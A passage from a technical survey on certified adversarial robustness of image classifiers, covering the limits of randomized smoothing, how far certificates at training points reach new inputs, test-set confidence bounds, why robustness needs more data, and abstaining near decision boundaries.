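The theorem is so strong because of its premise "for every base classifier", and an individual classifier may be far more robust than the theorem suggests. For the linear classifier in the background section, whose 3,072 weights all have the same size, the boundary was 1 away in ℓ2 but only 0.018 away in ℓ∞. For a linear classifier that uses a single input value, the boundary can be 1 away in both distances. With σ = 0.5, the top class gets 97.7% of the votes from both classifiers. A method that uses only the votes cannot distinguish the classifiers, so it can certify an ℓ∞ radius of at most 0.018 for either, while a method that uses the weights can certify the full distance for both.

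Pal and colleagues also gave up the freedom to use any base classifier, in their case to certify robustness to changes of any size in a few pixels. Earlier certificates for such changes came from a majority vote over many subsets of the pixels. Their classifier, Box-NN, instead labels boxes in the input space, and its certificates follow from the geometry of the boxes. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, it improved on the voting certificates over a wide range of attack sizes.

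Another way around the theorem is to vary the noise from one input to the next, since Blum and colleagues assume a single distribution for all inputs. Sun and colleagues mention Lyu and others' (2024) two-stage method for ℓ∞ changes, which divides a fixed amount of noise between the stages, but they consider it too inflexible to adapt to individual inputs.

How much the restriction to votes lowers certified accuracy depends on the radius. On CIFAR-10, covering all ℓ∞ changes of up to 2/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 0.43. Carlini and colleagues certified 65.5% of the images at a radius of 0.5, using a classifier pretrained on a much larger image collection. The best network from certified training in the section on verification reached 66.0% at 2/255. Covering changes of up to 8/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. Sun and colleagues certified 8.8% of the images at 1.75, while certified training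 reached 35% at 8/255.

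## Whether guarantees at known points reach new inputs

The certified percentages for verified, Lipschitz and smoothed networks in the last three sections come from test images. In use, a classifier receives inputs that nobody has labelled, and three kinds of guarantee can apply to them:

- A certificate at a training point xᵢ proves that the answer is constant within some radius R of xᵢ. If the classifier gives the training label and the true label is constant in that ball, the answer is also correct there. A new input at distance s from xᵢ inherits a radius of R − s, or nothing if s exceeds R.
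- A fresh certificate, which a program computes at the new input itself, proves that the answer is stable there. It does not prove that the answer is correct, because the right label is unknown.
- A test-set estimate of certified robust accuracy covers correctness as well as stability, but only on average. It bounds the share of future inputs that the classifier will both label correctly and certify, without identifying them.

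A certificate computed for a new input is useful even if an attacker has already altered that input. Suppose the attacker moved it by at most ε and the altered version has a certified radius of at least ε. The original then lies inside the certified ball, so the attack did not change the classifier's answer, though that answer may have been wrong already.

### How far new images lie from the training images

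Certificates at training points cover almost no new photographs. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) found that the distance from a CIFAR-10 image to its nearest neighbour in a training set of n images shrinks roughly like n^(−1/28), as if the images varied in only 28 independent directions. Even at that rate, doubling the training set brings the nearest image only about 2.4% closer. They estimate that it would take at least 10³¹ images to bring the nearest one to a distance of about 1.

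By the same formula, the ℓ2 distance from a new image to the nearest of 50,000 training images is typically about 8.7. The usual certified radius for Lipschitz networks, 36/255 or 0.14, is about one-sixtieth of that. Even a radius of 1.75, at which the smoothed classifier of Sun and colleagues certified 8.8% of the CIFAR-10 test images, is only a fifth of the distance.

*Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (2020) plots the ℓ2 distance to the nearest neighbour for 500 random CIFAR-10 training images, and very few have another image close by. The paper treats this separation as an advantage because it makes it easier to fit a network robustly to every training point. However, it also means that new images fall outside the balls around the training points where the guarantees hold.

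With enough data, training points would cover almost every new input. Prach and Lampert assume that the inputs lie in the unit cube and that some classifier is right within ℓ∞ distance δ of every input. They prove that the nearest-neighbour rule is then right throughout a ball of radius δ/2 around at least 99% of new inputs, on average, if it has

n ≥ 37 · ⌈1/δ⌉^d

training points, where ⌈1/δ⌉ is 1/δ rounded up. The proof has three steps:

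1. Inputs with different labels are at least 2δ apart, because otherwise the balls on which the assumed classifier is right would overlap.
2. A training point closer than δ to a new input therefore has the right label, and every training point with another label is at least 2δ away. The nearest-neighbour certificate derived earlier, half the difference between these distances, is then larger than δ/2.
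3. Divide the cube into ⌈1/δ⌉^d boxes with sides of at most δ. If a box has probability p, the chance that a new input falls into it but no training point does is at most p · exp(−np), which never exceeds 1/(e·n). Adding this up over all the boxes gives less than 1% for the stated n.

In two dimensions with δ = 0.1, 3,700 points are enough. In 3,072 dimensions, the formula gives 37 × 10³⁰⁷² points. The true requirement is much lower because the formula counts many boxes that no photograph would ever fall into, but the estimate of 10³¹ images suggests that the required dataset is still too large to collect.

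Certificates at the training points do not show whether a network is robust or fragile between the certified balls around those points.

### Robustness at training images and at test images

Trained networks seem to be less robust far from their training data. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, measured each test image's average distance to its nearest few training images. They compared features computed by a neural network because pixel distances are a poor measure of how similar photographs are. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network was less robust on test images farther from the training data. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, most test images were close to the training data and the networks resisted attacks well.

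This correlation may have another cause. A picture that is hard to classify can lie both far from other pictures and close to the decision boundary, without one causing the other.

Zhang and colleagues therefore also moved digits away from the training data. They multiplied every pixel value by a constant near 1 and added a constant near 0, which slightly changes the contrast or turns the black background grey. The networks still classified these digits about as accurately as before, but an attack that started from the changed digits found misclassified images a small distance away. The same happened with networks trained to have certificates at their training points.

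These attacks do not contradict any valid certificate. If pixel values run from −0.5 to 0.5 and the constants are 0.9 and 0, no value changes by more than 0.05, so a digit with a certified ℓ∞ radius of 0.3 keeps a radius of at least 0.25. A change of contrast can leave a digit fragile only if it changes some pixel values a lot or if the original digit had a small certified radius.

Zhang and colleagues also state that about half of the CIFAR-10 test images lie in such "blind spots". But their definition of a blind spot includes being easy to attack, and they note that a simple attack reduces the network's accuracy to below 50%, so the figure is weak evidence about how far those images are from the training data.

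Bosman and colleagues found no significant difference between the provable robustness radii of training and test images. For 12 fully connected MNIST networks with ordinary training, they took the largest provable ℓ∞ radius at each correctly classified image among the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images. They compared the two sets of radii with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which depends on the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

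With about 96 images on each side, that gap must reach about 20 percentage points to be significant at the 5% level. A network robust at some radius on 80% of the training images and 65% of the test images could easily show no significant difference. Bosman and colleagues did find one difference. The networks agreed more about which training images were robust, with an average rank correlation between two networks of 0.55, compared with 0.39 for test images.

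They also found no significant difference for adversarially trained networks on MNIST, but excluded their CIFAR-10 networks because too many cases remained unsolved. Prach and Lampert found that a Lipschitz network trained on CIFAR-10 to have certificates reached a certified robust accuracy of 93% on the training images but only 62% on the test images, at a radius of 36/255. Ordinary training does little to enlarge the robustness radius at any image, so it may leave training and test images about equally fragile. Training for robustness enlarges the radii at the training images, and only part of this improvement carries over to test images.

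### What 10,000 test inputs can establish

The test-set estimate is the only one of the three guarantees that covers correctness on unlabelled inputs. Count each test input as 1 if the classifier labels it correctly and certifies it at radius ε, and as 0 otherwise. The average over n test inputs, p̂, estimates the true certified robust accuracy p. If the inputs are independent draws from one distribution, and nobody used them to build or choose the classifier, Hoeffding's inequality states that

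P(|p̂ − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nt²).

Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives t = √(ln 40/(2n)). For n = 10,000, t is 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. The largest LipNeXt certified 81.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images at radius 36/255. Under these conditions, the certified share for new images of the same kind therefore lies between about 80.3% and 83.1% with 95% confidence.

This margin depends on the number of test inputs, n, but not on the input dimension or the size of the network. The estimate avoids the curse of dimensionality because it measures only how often certificates occur, not whether one holds at a particular point between the samples. With 500 test images, as in some of the ImageNet results for smoothing, the margin is 6.1 points, and with 100 images it is 13.6. Reducing it to 0.1 points would take about 1.8 million test inputs.

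The calculation applies to one classifier chosen in advance. If a researcher tests 20 classifiers on the same 10,000 inputs and reports the best, each margin must widen to 1.8 points so that all 20 hold at once. Many researchers have developed their methods while watching results on the CIFAR-10 test set, so the real uncertainty is probably larger than 1.4 points and hard to calculate. Training inputs are unsuitable because the classifier was also developed using them. The formula would give a margin of 0.6 points for 50,000 training inputs, but for the network certified on 93% of its training images, the rate on new inputs was 31 points lower.

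A useful robustness guarantee for unseen examples is easy to obtain from a held-out test set, as long as future inputs come from the same distribution. Zhang and colleagues remark that such a guarantee is hard to obtain, which is true when it is derived from the training set.

If the distribution changes, a new certificate computed at any single input is still valid, because its proof does not depend on the distribution. But estimates of how often inputs can be certified, and how often the certified answers are correct, may no longer hold. Suppose 10% of the inputs come from a new camera and the rest from the original source. If the classifier labels none of the new images correctly, overall certified robust accuracy falls from 81.7% to 73.5%. If all the inputs come from the new camera, results on the old test set provide no lower limit on certified robust accuracy.

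The estimate also assumes that the attacker alters a randomly drawn input. An attacker who can choose the starting input will choose one without a certificate. At 81.7% certified accuracy, the probability that the classifier mislabels or cannot certify at least one image is about 87% for ten random images and 98% for twenty. An uncertified image may still be hard to attack, but the attacker can try each one. Protection against this attacker requires a new certificate at the chosen input, because the average over the distribution provides none.

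### Why robustness needs more examples than accuracy

Prach and Lampert constructed a task on which learning an accurate classifier is easy and learning a robust one is practically impossible, although a perfect robust classifier exists. Each input has d values. The first d − 1 are +1 or −1, chosen at random, and an arbitrary fixed rule φ turns them into the label. The last value is +δ when the label is positive and −δ when it is negative, where δ is tiny.

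A classifier that looks only at the sign of the last value is always right, but a change of length δ can set that value to zero and erase what it shows about the label. A robust classifier has to ignore the last value, round the others to +1 or −1 and apply φ. It then withstands every change shorter than 1. But because φ is arbitrary, the label at one combination of values gives no information about the label at any other, so a learner can only guess the labels of combinations missing from its training set.

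In 23 dimensions there are 2²², or about 4.2 million, combinations, and 50,000 training examples cover at most 1.2% of them. Averaged over all rules φ, no learning method can then exceed a robust accuracy of 50.6%, which is close to chance. Yet a classifier can be correct within any distance below 1 of every training point, so it can have perfect certificates at the training points and still be guessing at new ones.

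In less extreme cases, robustness requires moderately more data. Prach and Lampert describe a result by Schmidt and colleagues (2018) for two classes with normally distributed, d-dimensional inputs. One training example can be enough to learn an accurate classifier, but learning one that is also robust to ℓ∞ changes of size ε requires at least on the order of ε²√d/log d examples.

A linear rule shows where the √d comes from. Let the class centres be θ and −θ, where every coordinate of θ is 1 or −1, and let the noise in each coordinate have standard deviation σ, a small multiple of d^(1/4). The rule's weight vector w is the average of n training examples, each multiplied by its label.

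- A new positive example has an average score w·x of about d. Even for n = 1, the noise in the score is of order σ²√d, a small multiple of d, so the answer is usually right.
- An attacker can lower the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. While noise dominates the weights, this is about ε · d · σ/√n, which can be much larger than d.
- The attack fails only if ε · σ/√n is small, so n must be of order ε²σ², or ε²√d.

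The noise that averaging removes hardly affects ordinary accuracy, but it gives an attacker many small weights to exploit. In 3,072 dimensions, √d is only about 55, so robustness in this example is harder to achieve but still feasible.

The network may also have to be larger. Prach and Lampert list *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning Is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) among the works that connect the difficulty with model size. Counting networks shows this connection in the task with the arbitrary rule φ. A fixed design with p 32-bit parameters gives at most 2^(32p) different networks, but there are 2^(2^(d−1)) possible rules, so p must be at least 2^(d−1)/32 for every rule to have its own robust network. With 40 free values, this is 34 billion parameters, whereas reading the last value takes a single weight. The exponent d−1 is the number of values that vary freely, which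 is the intrinsic dimension of the data. Storing ten copies of each value would multiply d by ten without making φ more complicated.

Prach and Lampert split the CIFAR-10 images into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. They then trained an ordinary network and a 1-Lipschitz network on images rebuilt from only some of the components. All figures are percentages, and the certified columns are for a radius of 36/255.

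| Components kept | Share of variance | Ordinary network, test accuracy | Certified, training images | Certified, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72 | 43 | 64 | 31 |
| 1–512 | 98 | 91 | 89 | 61 |
| 513–3,072 | 2 | 85 | 9 | 9 |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74 | 86 | 65 | 35 |
| all | 100 | 94 | 93 | 62 |

The last 2,560 components contain only 2% of the variance, but an ordinary network can classify 85% of the test images from them. Small changes can overwrite these components, so a robust network can hardly use them. The first 16 components are too large for small changes to overwrite, but what a network learns from them generalizes poorly to new images.

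The Lipschitz constraint does not seem to be what limits certified accuracy on new images. With a suitable loss, Prach and Lampert trained a fully connected 1-Lipschitz network to almost perfect certified accuracy on the training images, even at a radius of 1. By changing only the loss, they also trained one constrained design to either 93.2% ordinary accuracy or 61.7% certified accuracy. The design could therefore generalise and could fit the training data robustly, but they found no setting that gave both high ordinary accuracy and high certified accuracy on new images.

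### More data, real and generated

To measure the effect of data, Prach and Lampert trained networks on subsets of the CIFAR-10 training set, making more passes through the smaller subsets to keep total computation the same. Each doubling of the data added about 5 points of certified robust accuracy. Training longer on the same data helped much less, and the gains diminished.

The increase cannot continue at this rate. Results on MNIST and CIFAR-100 suggest an S-shaped curve that is flat near the level of guessing, rises steadily with the logarithm of n, and flattens again as it approaches 100%. Prach and Lampert suspect that networks improve because the nearest training image gets closer, since that distance shrinks roughly in proportion to the logarithm of n. This explanation is plausible but untested.

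Collecting more photographs in the CIFAR-10 format is difficult, so several groups have trained on images generated by diffusion models. Prach and Lampert cite *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (Altstidl et al., 2023) as one example. When Prach and Lampert trained with up to a million generated images, certified accuracy kept rising, but the gains eventually diminished for Lipschitz networks of a fixed size. The best Lipschitz result they knew of, also with a million generated images, was 78.1% at a radius of 36/255. Certified accuracy would have reached about 84% if it had risen from 62% at 50,000 images by 5 points with each doubling of the training data.

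Later networks have improved on this only slightly. With generated images, BRONet reached 78.3% and the largest LipNeXt 81.7%.

The 78.1% result drew on much more data than 50,000 photographs, because the researchers filtered the generated images with a model trained on 940 million other images. Prach and Lampert suggest that the lower quality of generated images may partly explain the diminishing gains.

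Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) studied how robustness to ℓ∞ changes grows with scale. They concluded that, with the techniques of the time, matching human performance on CIFAR-10 would take much more computation than training the large language models of that period. This is an extrapolation, and a better technique could change the estimate.

### Every classifier with two answers has a boundary

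More data can raise the share of inputs with certificates, but only a classifier that always gives the same answer can have a certificate of fixed radius at every possible input. In *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, Izza and Marques-Silva (2023) use this fact to argue against certification.

Like the true label, a classifier's answer must change somewhere on the line between two inputs that it labels differently, and points on either side of the change can be arbitrarily close. Stored images have a smallest step, a change of 1/255 in one value, but a single step can still change the answer. If a picture that the classifier labels "cat" is turned into one that it labels "dog" one step at a time, at least one of those steps must change the label.

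In one example, the training points 0, 0.3 and 0.4 have one label and 0.7 and 1 have the other. A standard program learns a boundary at about 0.6946. A check at the training points would show that the classifier is robust for every ε below 0.0054, the distance from 0.7 to the boundary, but at an input on the boundary the classifier is not robust for any positive ε.

Izza and Marques-Silva also searched for such pairs in trained networks. They joined two copies of a network and used a complete verifier to look for any two inputs within ε of each other that the network classifies differently. For three fully connected networks, the verifier found a pair at every ℓ∞ distance from 0.1 down to 0.001, in less than a minute each. For two convolutional networks, it timed out after an hour.

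Izza and Marques-Silva correctly conclude that testing local robustness at sampled inputs cannot establish robustness everywhere, but they go too far when they add that any classifier declared locally robust "is guaranteed not to be so". A local certificate is a claim about one input, so a decision boundary elsewhere does not make it false. Such a boundary also does not invalidate the results of the verification competitions, which concern specified inputs. In their first version, they called efforts to certify robustness "necessarily futile", but in the version published in 2025 they say only that such efforts "can be ineffective".

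Part of the disagreement is over a definition by Cohen and colleagues, which requires a guarantee that the classifier's answer is constant within "some set" around any input. Izza and Marques-Silva take this set to be a ball of the same radius everywhere. If the radius may vary, it can shrink towards zero at the decision boundary, and only inputs exactly on the boundary have no certificate.

The boundary also matters less if no realistic input lies near it, which can happen when the classes are separated and the boundary runs through the gap between them. Izza and Marques-Silva reply that nobody can reliably infer the distribution of inputs from a tiny fraction of the input space, and that inputs may drift over time. They see more promise in explicit rules that exclude impossible inputs, but they know of no work on robustness that uses such rules.

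### Refusing to answer near the boundary

A classifier can also abstain whenever it cannot certify its answer at a chosen radius ε. Izza and Marques-Silva attribute this proposal to Leino and colleagues (2021), and GloRo training implements it with an extra "not certified" label. Two inputs that receive different class labels are then more than 2ε apart, because otherwise their certified balls would share a point. Between regions with different class labels, the classifier abstains.

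An attacker who moves a correctly classified input by at most ε cannot obtain a wrong answer. If the altered input has a certificate of at least ε, it gets the same answer as the original. Otherwise, the classifier refuses to answer. This holds even if the original input has no certificate of its own.

Abstaining when the certified radius is too small also withholds some correct answers. The largest LipNeXt classifies 92.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly and certifies 81.7% at a radius of 36/255. If it abstained below that radius, it would withhold correct answers on 11.0% of the images. On ImageNet, the largest LipNeXt classifies 57.0% of the images correctly and certifies 41.2%, so it would withhold more than a quarter of its correct answers.

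An attacker can force further refusals. In a Lipschitz network, the certified radius shrinks by at most the distance the input moves, so an image is sure to keep a radius of 36/255 after an attack of that size only if it started with at least 72/255. On CIFAR-10, 68.6% of images are correctly classified with a radius of at least 72/255, so an attacker could cause up to 24.1% to lose a correct answer to a refusal. Without abstention, an attacker could turn at most 11.0% of images from right to wrong. Abstaining therefore replaces possible errors with a larger number of possible refusals, which is worthwhile if an error is much worse than asking a person. However, an attacker could also overwhelm the people who review refusals.

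When the data are spread out in high dimension, a classifier that abstains near its decision boundary can end up refusing almost every input. For example, if inputs are distributed evenly over a unit sphere in 500 dimensions and the boundary is the equator, a classifier that abstains within 0.1 of the boundary would refuse about 97% of them.

Abstaining only when there is no certificate also does not prevent wrong answers that are certified as stable. In the traffic-sign experiments by Franco and colleagues, about one in forty certified answers was wrong.
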